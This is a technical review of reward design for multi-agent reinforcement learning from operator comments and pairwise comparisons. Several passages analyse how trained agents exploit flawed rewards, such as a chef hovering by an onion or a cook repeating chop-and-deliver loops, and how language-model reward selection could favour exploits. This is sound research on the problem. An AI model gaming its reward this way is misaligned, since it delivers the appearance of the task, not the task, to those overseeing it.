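The distance term rewards the red chef for being near the onion, which isn't quite what the person asked for. The chef has to stand in a cell next to the onion to pick it up, and it loses one point per step if it stands there and does nothing. If the simulation records a carried onion at the carrier's own position, the chef can get a perfect score of zero by picking up the onion and never putting it down.

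In one of the three kitchens, a counter divides the cooks, so they have to pass food across it. Suppose the red chef chops the onion, which earns 10 points from the original reward, and passes it over. The onion then sits four cells away for the last 100 steps because the team hasn't learned to finish the salad. The chef loses 400 points for distance, but would have lost only 100 by staying beside the onion. With the original reward weighted at 0.64 and the distance penalty at 0.36, the chef gains 6.4 points for chopping and loses 108 for the extra distance. Discounting narrows the gap, but the loss is still larger than the gain.

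A team that can already deliver salads has much less reason to do this, because delivering the full three-vegetable salad earns 200 points and ends the episode, which also stops the distance penalty. The risk is greatest for a team that can't deliver yet, which is the kind of team the comments are meant to help.

Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to hover. The chef would earn about one point for each cell it moved towards the onion and lose about one for each cell it moved away, so standing still would earn almost nothing. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) cites a proof by Devlin and Kudenko (2011) that such shaping also preserves a team's Nash equilibria. But if the rose chef could fetch the onion equally well, both arrangements would remain equilibria. Shaping could make the team more likely to learn the arrangement the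 person asked for, but it wouldn't make that arrangement worth more than the other.

### Results in the simulated kitchen

In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, three cooks work in a kitchen of 7×7 cells, and each sees only the 5×5 area around itself. The cooks choose high-level actions such as "get the onion". The experiments cover three kitchens (an open one, the divided one and a cramped one) and two recipes (lettuce and tomato, with or without onion). The baselines are MAPPO, IPPO and an average of two earlier methods designed for high-level actions. M3HF trains the cooks with IPPO, and it did better than every baseline in all six combinations of kitchen and recipe, with three random seeds for each.

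The detailed comparisons all use the divided kitchen and the three-vegetable salad:

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
| IPPO without comments | 27.4 |
| One round of comments, at the start | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without parsing | 45.3 |
| Parsed comments, weights not adjusted by score | 68.7 |
| Full M3HF | 102.7 |
| Best hand-written extra reward | 94.9 |

Repeated comments clearly helped more than a single early round, probably because the person could respond to the team's mistakes. It is less clear how much comments improve on a hand-written reward. The best hand-written one rewarded a cook for picking up or chopping any ingredient, and it came close to M3HF's return of 102.7. In the paper's comparison with hand-written rewards, though, M3HF has a return of 164.8 on the same task after 400 of the 1,000 training iterations. The paper doesn't explain the difference,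 and the size of M3HF's advantage depends on which number is right.

Commenting takes little work from an operator because there are at most five rounds. But Wang and colleagues don't report who gave the comments, how many people took part or how much they knew about machine learning, so we can't tell from the results whether someone without that knowledge would do as well.

In the test of poor feedback, a simulated commenter told the team after each generation that it had made two salads and had nothing to improve. The team finished slightly below plain IPPO, which shows that empty praise does little damage. But the comment contained no instruction to follow, so a confident wrong instruction, such as sending all three cooks to the onion, would be a harder test.

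In another test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reviewed the recordings in place of a person. Its comments helped little. They were vague, such as "improve coordination", whereas the person had pointed out that the cooks were using the wrong vegetable. The model dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what current models could do.

The paper also tests M3HF in simulated five-a-side football. People usually watched the first 60 seconds of play and commented, for example, that players should run into space. M3HF beat the baselines on most measures, including the share of matches won.

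### When the comment is right and the reward is wrong

Wang and colleagues assume that the original reward is correct, so their weight rule hinders an operator who is correcting a wrong reward. In the wildfire example, the rule would subtract $\beta$ from the weight of the chief's comment even if the team saved the whole village and lost only one tree.

This lowers the comment's weight but doesn't remove it, because the rule adjusts each term only once, while it is the newest. With the example values, a comment that fails the comparison has a weight of 0.31, against 0.41 for one that passes. An operator who disagrees with the reward could repeat the comment, and after a second failed comparison the two copies would have a combined weight of 0.49, against 0.46 for the original reward. For the same reason, a harmful comment wouldn't disappear unless $\beta$ were large. The paper's proof that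 bad feedback does limited damage describes the weight of an unhelpful comment as eventually reaching zero, but the printed rule doesn't ensure this.

The comparison is also only a rough test of a comment, even when the original reward is correct. The team trains for another 5,000 episodes between the two scores and would often have improved anyway, so a useless comment can look helpful. The three cooks also share the original reward, so one rise or fall in the score adjusts the new terms of all three. If good advice to the green chef raises the score more than bad advice to the rose chef lowers it, both gain weight.

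The formal guarantee has the same limitation, as it covers only the original reward. If $\pi_0$ is the team at the start and $\pi_K$ the team after $K$ rounds of comments, then

$$J_{\text{ori}}(\pi_K)-J_{\text{ori}}(\pi_0)\ \ge\ \sum_{j}\Delta r_{j}-(\delta-\epsilon)$$

where the sum adds up the gains from helpful comments, $\delta$ limits the damage from unhelpful ones and $\epsilon$ is how far training may fall short of the best policy. If the original reward is wrong, the inequality guarantees progress on the wrong task. It is also very loose. With the example weights and one helpful comment before a bad one, the formula for $\delta$ allows a loss of over 8,000 points, when a properly made three-vegetable salad earns about 230. The proof further assumes that training gets close to the best policy for any reward, although the method exists because training struggles with the original one.

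The kitchen's own reward may be flawed. Chopping a vegetable earns 10 points, and a wrongly delivered item goes back to where it started. If the vegetable comes back whole, a cook can chop it, deliver it alone, and then chop it again. The main text sets the penalty for a wrong delivery at 50 points, so each round trip loses points. The appendix sets it at 5, so each round trip earns 5 points, minus 0.1 per step. A person watching would rightly tell the cook to stop. But unless the team learned to make real salads before the next comparison, its score on the original reward would drop and the comment would get less weight.

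### Letting the comment overrule the reward

An earlier method, ITERS, assumes the opposite, that the reward may be wrong and the person's feedback will contradict it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents the method, which is designed for a single agent. Training pauses regularly to show the user the ten episodes that score highest under the current reward, because these show what the reward encourages. The user marks any unwanted part of an episode and explains what was wrong with it by pointing to a feature, an action or a simple rule.

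The software then creates 10,000 variations of each marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation picked out and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these to predict how many times the user has marked behaviour like the agent's most recent steps. If $\hat n_t$ is that prediction, the agent trains on

$$r_t=R_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\hat n_t$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ is a fixed number. The penalty grows each time the user marks the same behaviour again, and no rule reduces it when the original score falls.

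In the simplest of three experiments, an agent on a small grid earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but turning was free. Walking four steps to the goal scored −3 and turning on the spot forever scored 0, so the agent kept turning. A simulated user marked runs of four turns. With $\lambda=0.1$, three marks make the penalty about 0.3 per step, so ten steps of turning score about −3, the same as the walk. The agent then learned to reach the goal, performing as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

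The other tasks were driving without constant lane changes and managing stock without constant deliveries. Gajcin and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds and a simulated user in place of real ones. At the best settings, the simulated user marked an average of 3 stretches in the grid task, 4.34 in the stock task and 123.33 in the driving task, where the unwanted behaviour took many more forms.

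The results depend heavily on $\lambda$, which worked best at 0.1 on the grid task, 0.5 on the stock task and 2 on the driving task. Lower values often left the fault uncorrected, and on the grid 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, probably because large penalties also discouraged good behaviour. These agents were not trained on the true reward, but the researchers tried several values of $\lambda$ by hand and compared the resulting agents with one that was. An operator would not have that agent for comparison and would have to judge each value by watching the team.

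ITERS has nothing like M3HF's weight rule, so a mistaken user can spoil a good reward. When a comment and a reward conflict, neither method has independent evidence about which is wrong. One remedy might be to keep M3HF's weight rule but let the operator compare recordings from before and after the change, without knowing which is which. The comment would gain weight if the operator preferred the later recordings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* takes a related approach with single agents, learning a correction to the original reward from such comparisons.

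### Language models that design the whole reward

More recent work gives the language model a larger role. In *CRAFT* (2025), a method for teams of robots, the model receives a failed reward function and written advice, then writes a replacement. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the total reward between 0 and 1, which avoids rewards of wildly different sizes, and a warning that the advice may not account for what information is available to calculate the reward.

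Urgun and Gungor use no human comments. Their language model writes four reward programs, and a two-cook team trains on each. The model is then given the results, along with measurements of the teamwork, such as whether the extra reward goes mostly to one cook, and writes four more programs. The program that brings the most task reward is selected. Compared with the game's default reward of 20 points per soup, this raised deliveries per episode from 0.15 to 7.65 in a kitchen built around a ring-shaped corridor and from 1.60 to 5.15 in one that requires handovers.

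*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) gives better evidence on what the language model needs to see. The model can read the simulation's code, examine recordings with its own analysis programs and run trial training sessions. In one kitchen, it found that the cooks never used the second pot in eight recorded episodes, and a revised reward raised deliveries from nine to twelve. In a simulated battle, the team trained on its first reward won 22 of 256 episodes. The revised reward dropped penalties for losing individual units, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and changed several other terms, and the team then won 238. An operator might otherwise have to spot and describe faults like these.

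Urgun then trained new teams with the finished rewards in situations that the model hadn't seen while designing those rewards. The teams won an average of 89.9 per cent of battles, against 51.0 with the simulation's built-in reward. When the model had only standard training statistics, the figure was 84.2 per cent, so most of the gain didn't require the recordings. Full access also took 155 calls to the model instead of 18. Each result averages ten training seeds but comes from a single search for a reward, so another search might produce a different gap.

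Both methods choose the winning program by task reward alone. Urgun and Gungor argue that this prevents reward hacking, and it does reject programs whose extra terms distract the cooks from delivering soup. But if the task reward is wrong, this rule will pick whichever program exploits it best, and a program that corrected the fault would probably score lower and be rejected. The simplest change for an operator who doubts the task reward would be to choose the winner by watching the trained teams. *GARDEN* develops only six programs for each kind of task, so there would be 15 pairs to compare in each training situation. Neither paper tests selection by a person.

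## Learning a team reward from human comparisons

An operator who can't explain what a team is doing wrong may still be able to say which of two episodes went better. In preference learning, a person compares many pairs of recorded episodes, and software trains a reward model, usually a neural network, to give higher returns to the episodes the person picked. The team then trains on the model's rewards. Unlike M3HF, this doesn't require the person to describe the fault, but it takes far more of their time.

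### From choices to a reward

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model gives episodes $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the returns $\hat R(\sigma_1)$ and $\hat R(\sigma_2)$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma_1$ is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma_1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma_2)}}$$

For returns of 3 and 1, this is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the person's choices as probable as possible. The model changes little if the person picks the first episode, but if they pick the second, which had a predicted probability of 0.12, training narrows the gap between the two predicted returns or reverses it.

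Only the difference between the returns matters, so 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. The size of the difference reflects how consistently people choose. If they pick the first episode 88 times in 100, the fitted difference is about 2, and if they pick it 99 times in 100, it is 4.6. A minor preference that everyone shares can therefore produce a larger difference than an important one that is hard to spot in a recording.

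### Why team comparisons leave credit open

For a team, the modelled return is often a sum of one part per agent, and the formula uses only the sum. Suppose two aircraft produced the return of 3. The model could assign 3 to the first aircraft and 0 to the second, or 1.5 to each. Both splits give a predicted probability of 0.88, so whichever episode the person picks, the choice is not evidence for one split over the other.

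The same problem arises across time steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the likelihood doesn't change if the model moves an episode's whole reward to the last step. They add a penalty for sudden changes in reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty improved results in two of their four simulated tasks and made little difference in the others.

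The split matters if each agent trains on its own share, because an aircraft might then earn 1.5 for doing nothing. It also matters when the model has to score a new episode in which the first aircraft has a different partner. It doesn't matter if the agents train on the total and keep producing episodes like these.

Comparisons can settle the question if they change one agent at a time. Suppose that an idle aircraft contributes 0 and that the two aircraft's contributions add up. The operator compares the original episode with one in which the first aircraft does the same as before and the second stays idle. The operator should pick the original half the time if the true split is 3 and 0, and about 82 per cent of the time if it is 1.5 and 1.5. A couple of dozen such comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish the two splits, but ordinary recordings rarely contain such pairs.

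### Labelling individual boats

A more direct remedy is to ask the person about individual agents. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests this on simulated unmanned boats. Five boats defend an island against five faster attackers that head straight for it. The labeller marks each defending boat in an episode as good or poor, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares every good boat with every poor one in the same episode.

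Kim and colleagues divide the feedback into three types. Intra-agent feedback is about a boat's own behaviour, such as staying inside a permitted area. Inter-agent feedback is about how boats affect each other, for example by crossing paths dangerously. Intra-team feedback, which the paper also calls inter-team, is about strategy, such as which boat takes on which attacker. The types help labellers organise what they see but don't affect the learning.

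The experiments tested one rule of each type. The labels came from a script rather than from people. ChatGPT wrote the script, which checked the episode logs against each rule and was later used to measure whether the boats had improved.

| Rule | Reward model's accuracy, team labels | Accuracy, boat labels | Rule satisfied before → after | Island defended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 84.7% |
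| Don't cross paths dangerously | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 89.5% |
| One boat per attacker | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 88.7% |

Labelling individual boats helped most with the two rules that involve several boats, as expected if the difficulty was credit assignment. When the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the labels at random, accuracy on these two rules fell only to 95.0 and 91.0 per cent. A person, however, is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly.

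The boats' behaviour improved much less than one might expect from the accuracy figures. They satisfied the rule on dangerous crossings only 45 per cent of the time, even though the reward model for that rule was nearly perfect. The study didn't train any boats on the reward model learned from team labels, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from labelling boats individually.

The improvement may have been small partly because the boats still trained on their original reward, with the learned reward multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ and added at the end of each episode. Before this extra training, the boats defended the island in 85.3 per cent of episodes. This rate stayed fairly stable with $\lambda$ at 5 or less, but at 25 or more it fell to zero for the two rules shown in the paper. The approach therefore suits an operator who thinks the original reward is incomplete, but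 not one who thinks it is wrong.

The model also learns nothing from comparing boats within an episode if all five break the rule, because there is no good boat to compare with a poor one. If a team always fails together, this kind of feedback can't help until there are episodes in which some boats follow the rule and others break it.

### A separate teacher for each agent

Comparing teammates makes sense only if they do similar jobs. It would be hard to say whether a lookout did better than a driver. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each agent its own teacher, who compares that agent's behavior in two short stretches of play. The method fits a reward model for each agent and adds the models' outputs to get a team reward. The team then trains with QMIX on this reward alone, without the original one.

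The teachers in the experiments were hand-written rules. In a simulated phone factory, for example, three agents set the speeds of three production stages. The teacher for the middle stage gave points for that stage's output and for the number of finished phones, and subtracted points for energy use and for overfull queues at that stage and the next. A human teacher using the same criteria would have to monitor much more than one machine.

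Teams trained on these comparisons did about as well as teams trained with QMIX on the true reward, both in the factory and in three simple coordination games. This shows that comparisons can recover the information in a sensible set of hand-written scores, but not that people without such scores could provide equally good comparisons.

The study also compared the method with two others that learn from a single label for the whole team. When the agents' teachers disagreed, these two methods received a random label, meant to represent an overloaded human judge. A real person would probably do better than chance, so the test favoured separate teachers.

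The theory assumes that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's true return, and that the agent's gain is larger than any loss to the others. Suppose one aircraft's teacher rewards it for putting out a burning tree that another aircraft was about to reach. If the first aircraft gains 5 and the other loses 6, the second assumption fails.

To guard against this, Mu and colleagues add a penalty when the model gives a lower team total to the stretch that one agent's teacher prefers. But the penalty doesn't correct the teacher's judgement. If the teacher prefers something that harms the team, the penalty pushes the learned team total towards agreeing with that teacher. In their tests, removing the penalty made training only slightly less stable, probably because the rules already took teamwork into account.

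If all the assumptions hold, a policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium under the true objective. This guarantee is fairly weak because an equilibrium can be a poor convention.

### Training without a reward model

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, keep whole-team comparisons but skip the separate reward model. They use the fact that a set of values implies a reward. If $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is the value of a joint action and $V_{\text{tot}}$ the value of a state, the implied reward is

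$$\hat r(s,\mathbf a)=Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\left[V_{\text{tot}}(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For example, if a joint action has a value of 5 and leads to a state worth 4, with $\gamma=0.99$, the implied reward is 1.04. The method puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the values until they predict the labeller's choices.

The team value has to come from the agents' individual values, and the choice of mixing network matters. O-MAPL uses a weighted sum,

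$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i w_i q_i+b,\qquad w_i\ge 0$$

where another network sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ from the team's observations and actions. Because the mix is linear in the agents' values, the preference objective is concave in those values, so it has no inferior peaks where training could get stuck. A mixing network with two layers loses this property, and earlier work found that such networks also overfit small datasets. The guarantee is only theoretical, because the agents' values are themselves the outputs of neural networks.

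Each agent then learns its policy by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those from good joint actions. The weight at a given step is $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$ for every agent, where $\beta$ controls how selective the imitation is. If one aircraft circles uselessly while the other makes an excellent drop, both actions get the same weight. This effect should average out if the recordings also show good drops during which the circling aircraft did something else. The mixing network divides credit among the agents, but the person's team-level choices don't show whether the division is right.

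No people labelled these episodes either. In one set of labels, the preferred episode was always the one from the better-performing teams' dataset. The other set came from GPT-4o, which was given details such as the units' health and positions. With 2,000 labelled pairs per task, O-MAPL trained teams for 19 battles in StarCraft II, and GPT-4o's labels led to a higher win rate than the dataset labels in 18 of them. This is encouraging for automated labelling, but winning a battle is a clear and familiar goal. An operator's unusual preference would be harder for a language model to infer.

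With the dataset labels, O-MAPL's average win rate was about 11 percentage points higher than that of a method that first learned a reward and then trained a team on it. That method used a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing O-MAPL's adjustable weights with VDN's plain sum lowered the win rate by less than 3 points on average, so the mixing network contributed fairly little, at least in these battles.

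### Which episodes the data must contain

O-MAPL learns only from recordings, and no labelling method can make up for recordings that omit the important alternatives. Zhang and colleagues prove which alternatives are needed to find a Nash equilibrium from recorded comparisons. The data must cover the equilibrium and every unilateral deviation from it, in which any one agent switches to any other policy while the rest keep theirs. With this coverage, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium. Data that cover only the equilibrium policy are not enough.

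Their counterexample uses two games in which one player wants a high payoff and the other wants a low one. In both games, the same two pairs of actions each give a payoff of 0.5, but a different pair is the equilibrium in each game. The games differ only in the payoff when one player switches alone, which is 0 or 1 depending on the game and the player. No person or algorithm that sees only the two pairs can tell which game it is.

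Covering unilateral deviations takes far less data than covering every joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have nearly 10 million joint actions for a single decision, and only 41 of these are the equilibrium or a unilateral deviation from it.

The counterexample doesn't carry over directly to a cooperative team. When all agents share one return, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium. A cautious central learner that treats the team as a single agent could in principle find a good policy if the data cover the best policy well. The theorem also assumes a separate label for each player, but a person choosing between two team episodes gives only one label for the whole team.

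Varied data still helped in the paper's cooperative experiments. In the cooking game Overcooked, the researchers mixed 960 episodes from different pairs of cooks and simulated the labels from the game's returns. They then trained new teams with VDN:

| Both cooks fully trained | One fully trained, one weaker | Both weaker | Both random | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
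| 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 35 |
| 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 222 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 239 |

With only expert episodes, the reward model had almost no differences to learn from. Replacing a quarter of the data with episodes in which one cook was weaker raised the return from 35 to 222. Such comparisons help with credit assignment because one cook's skill changes while the other stays expert. However, the mix made almost no difference in a simple task where agents spread out to cover landmarks. In a chasing game that required precise movement, a higher share of expert episodes mattered more than variety.

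An operator can apply this by weakening or replacing one agent at a time and recording the resulting episodes. With three aircraft, the operator records the normal team, then three more sets of episodes, each with a different aircraft flying an earlier version of its policy. These recordings cover only a few of the possible deviations, but they provide more useful comparisons than recordings of the best team alone.

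### When the person is also a teammate

In some teams, the person who labels the comparisons also does part of the work. Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, model this as a two-player game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot shows the human pairs of episodes in which they worked together and learns the reward from the human's choices.

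The difficulty depends on how many policies the human is willing to follow, which the paper calls human flexibility, and on how much information the robot has about them. The robot may have access to the human's real actions for only part of its training. After that it has to simulate them, and in this study the simulated actions were random. This causes another credit problem, because a person might reject an episode over something absurd the simulated partner did, which would also lower the rating of the robot's own actions.

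In the easiest case, which Bhambri and colleagues call specified orchestration, the human sticks to one policy and the robot has full access to it. The human is then a predictable part of the robot's environment, so the problem reduces to preference learning for a single agent. Bhambri and colleagues treat performance in this case as a rough upper limit for the harder cases.

A fixed plan also seems easier for people. In a study where 20 non-experts made and delivered soup with an artificial partner, task success was 100 per cent when people followed a plan set in advance and 50 per cent when they didn't. Without the plan, they also took longer over each action and reported more frustration. The study was about how people work beside an agent and didn't test whether a robot can learn a good reward from their comparisons. The tests of learning algorithms used simulated driving and robot movement,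 with a simulated agent in place of the human.

### What a goal shift requires

A goal shift always requires new labels, because even a new model would reproduce the old reward if it were fitted to the old comparisons. Mixing old and new labels isn't much better. Suppose 900 old comparisons favour a fast, reckless team over a slow, careful one, and after the goal changes the operator adds 100 that favour the careful team. A model trained on all 1,000 will still predict a 90 per cent chance that a person prefers the reckless team.

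Some of the old labels may still be valid, though. If one episode was both faster and safer than another, it is better under either goal. The operator can keep such comparisons and concentrate on pairs where speed and safety conflict.

If the new goal adds a requirement and the old reward still holds, the operator can train a second reward model for the requirement alone and add its output to the old reward, as in the boat study. If the new goal contradicts the old one, the operator should retrain the existing model on valid labels or replace it. The operator has to replace a model that lacks the necessary inputs; for example, a model that receives only the aircraft's positions can't learn a preference about smoke over the village. O-MAPL has no separate reward to edit, so the operator has to retrain the values and policies together when the goal changes.

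Labeling new comparisons may take people many hours. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 episodes for each reward model, and an episode lasts up to 300 simulated seconds. A person watching at five times normal speed would need up to 167 hours to label them for one rule. At a minute per pair, labeling O-MAPL's 2,000 comparisons would take 33 hours. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs many comparisons, and they call reducing that number a key challenge, particularly when real people must provide the feedback.

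The old recordings may also be unsuitable, even with new labels. If no aircraft guarded the village in them, the operator has no example of guarding to prefer. Methods that learn only from recordings usually make this worse by discouraging behaviour that the recordings don't contain. Zhang and colleagues found that teams trained without this restriction scored zero in Overcooked, but after a goal change it would keep the team close to its old behaviour. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that the teachers judge the team's current behaviour. However, their goal stayed the same, and none of these studies measured how many new comparisons a changed goal would need.

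## Changing the reward during training without breaking what was learned

The team usually has to switch to a new reward term partway through training, whether the term comes from an operator's comments or comparisons. The switch can damage what the team has already learned, even if the new term is sensible. Potential-based shaping is the standard way to add a reward without changing which behaviour is best, and its mathematics also shows what goes wrong when the operator changes the reward midway.

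### Why the extra reward cancels out

Shaping starts from a potential $\Phi$, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For an aircraft carrying water, the potential might rise as it gets closer to the fire. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

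$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice in the sum. The team gains $\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ when it reaches the state at step $t$ and loses the same amount when it leaves, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. The team can influence the final state but not the starting one, so the final state needs a potential of zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) includes this condition in its definition. In a very long episode, discounting makes the final term negligible anyway.

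If this condition holds and the whole team shares the extra reward, every joint policy's expected return changes by the same constant:

$$J'(\pi)=J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$$

The ranking of joint policies therefore stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves the best policy for a single agent, and that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

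A reward that cancels over an episode is still useful because agents learn from individual steps. An aircraft that gets a small reward for approaching the fire can start learning before it first reaches the fire by luck. For simple Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting each value estimate at the state's potential and letting experience correct it.

### What shaping changes in a team

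In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, even if only some of the agents receive it, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

An experiment with a small two-agent game showed this. The first agent can play safe, which earns 9, or take a risk, after which both agents choose between two actions. If their choices match, they earn 10; otherwise they lose 10. Without shaping, independent Q-learners found the 10-point plan 72 per cent of the time. Shaping potentials that favoured matching raised this to 100 per cent. Potentials that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero, but the agents played safe and never settled on mismatching, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium.

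An operator can use reward shaping to guide a team towards a preferred convention, but a badly chosen potential function can trap the team in a worse one.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried a bonus that was not potential-based. The agents received 10 for taking the risk and 30 for mismatching, so mismatching gave a total reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching, and the agents learned to mismatch. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves in general that rewards that are not potential-based can change a game's equilibria.

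### When the potential changes partway

Suppose the potential is a weighted sum of features, such as how close the aircraft are to the village and how far apart they fly. A new instruction changes the weights, which changes the potential of many states. If this happens mid-episode, the terms no longer cancel.

Take a two-step episode with a discount of 0.9. The first and last states have a potential of 0 and the middle state has 0.5. The team earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 on the first step. On the second it pays 0.5, which discounting reduces to 0.45:

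$$0.9\times 0.5-0.9\times 0.5=0$$

Now suppose the operator's instruction raises the middle state's potential to 1.5 after the first step. The team was paid at the old value and has to pay back at the new one:

$$0.9\times 0.5-0.9\times 1.5=-0.9$$

In general, revising the potential of the state reached at step $t$ leaves an extra term of $\gamma^{t}[\Phi_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\Phi_{\text{new}}(s_t)]$ in the return. In this example, a route through the middle state has a return 0.9 lower than a route that avoids it, even if both earn the same task reward.

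*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) gives a simple solution. When an agent leaves a state, its reward is reduced by the potential that the state had when the agent arrived. The second step then subtracts 0.5 again, so the total is zero, and the new value of 1.5 applies from the next arrival.

They tested this with potentials that never settled, giving a state a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time an agent entered it. A single agent still learned the shortest route through a maze, which takes 41 steps, but learned it more slowly. In a version of the two-agent game where playing safe earned only 5, pairs with random potentials still reached only the original equilibria. These pairs reached the best equilibrium more often than pairs without shaping, which reached it less than 10 per cent of the time. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses the same form of shaping to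 reward agents for their estimated contributions to a team, because the estimates change during training.

The operator can also avoid the residue by changing the weights only between episodes, as Keddouri and colleagues did in their study of changing instructions, published in July 2026. They list the residue as one of four causes of failure, but it can't have arisen within their episodes. The other three involve what the team keeps from earlier episodes.

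### Old rewards in the replay buffer

After a change of weights, the replay buffer of a method such as QMIX contains rewards from both the old and the new instructions.

Suppose an aircraft can fly north or south, and either choice ends the episode with a task reward of 10. Under the old instruction, the aircraft's position has a potential of 1 and it usually flies north, so the buffer records 10 − 1 = 9 for north. The new instruction raises the potential of that position to 5. The aircraft starts flying south, and the buffer records 10 − 5 = 5. Although the two directions are equally good, north now looks 4 points better. Shaping worked correctly within each episode, but the team is comparing rewards shaped under different instructions.

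If the aircraft had flown in both directions equally often under each instruction, both would average 7 and the error would disappear. The problem is therefore worst when the team's behaviour changes along with the reward, as the operator usually wants.

The buffer in the July 2026 study holds 5,000 episodes, so half of it would still contain old rewards 2,500 episodes after a reward change. The team's value estimates were also learned from the old rewards and need time to adjust.

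PPO avoids most of this because it learns from recent episodes. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of single-agent tests, describes PPO as more robust to changing rewards than a method that reuses old experience. But PPO needs more new experience to learn the same thing, and its value estimates also lag behind a change in the reward.

### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct remedy is to recompute the stored rewards. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning from human feedback, does this every time its reward model changes. This made learning more stable and improved performance in simulated robot tasks. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a simulated walker did worse when its early experience kept the original reward labels. Both studies used single agents.

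With potential-based shaping, the software has to recompute both terms of each stored reward, the potential of the state the agent leaves and that of the state it enters. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that updating only the second recreates the mismatch. If both are up to date, the stored data are the same as if the new potential had applied from the start. This takes little memory, about 650,000 numbers for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps with five features.

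Recomputing corrects the rewards but can't add behaviour the team never tried. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that experience gathered by a policy suited to one set of weights can harm training for another. It proposes keeping a second buffer of episodes chosen to vary in their results on each objective.

Clearing the buffer is simpler, but it discards experience that is still useful, such as how to find water. The team also has to learn from very few episodes at first. Clearing it may be acceptable if simulation needs little compute, since refilling the buffer would take 5 per cent of the 100,000 training episodes in the July 2026 study.

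The other two remedies control how the weights change. Phase freezing divides training into long phases and changes the weights only at the start of each, so an operator's instruction may not take effect until the next phase. The buffer also still holds old rewards early in each phase. With phases of 25,000 episodes, for example, they would remain there for the first fifth of each phase.

Exponential smoothing moves the weights part of the way towards their new values after each episode:

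$$w_t=\alpha\,w_{\text{new}}+(1-\alpha)\,w_{t-1}$$

With $\alpha=0.2$, a weight that should rise from 0 to 5 becomes 1, then 1.8, then 2.44, and reaches 4.94 after 20 episodes. This smoothing evens out brief fluctuations but barely delays a lasting change. At that point, nearly all the episodes in a 5,000-episode buffer would still have the old rewards.

Another option is to reduce the extra reward gradually to zero, which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes as a way to preserve the best policy. The team then finishes training on the task reward alone, so the operator's influence lasts only if the team has settled into a convention that it keeps once the extra reward is gone.

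### Smoothing and freezing on three tasks

Keddouri and colleagues tested smoothing and freezing, but did not recompute the stored rewards or clear the buffer in any run. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, turned instructions such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" into weights between 0 and 5 for five hand-designed features. The instructions changed on a schedule, and no person gave them during training. In the naive condition, the software queried the model again before every episode, so the weights could change up to 100,000 times in a run, both because the instructions changed and because the model's answers varied at random. The researchers chose this as an extreme case, and no real operator would revise an instruction so often.

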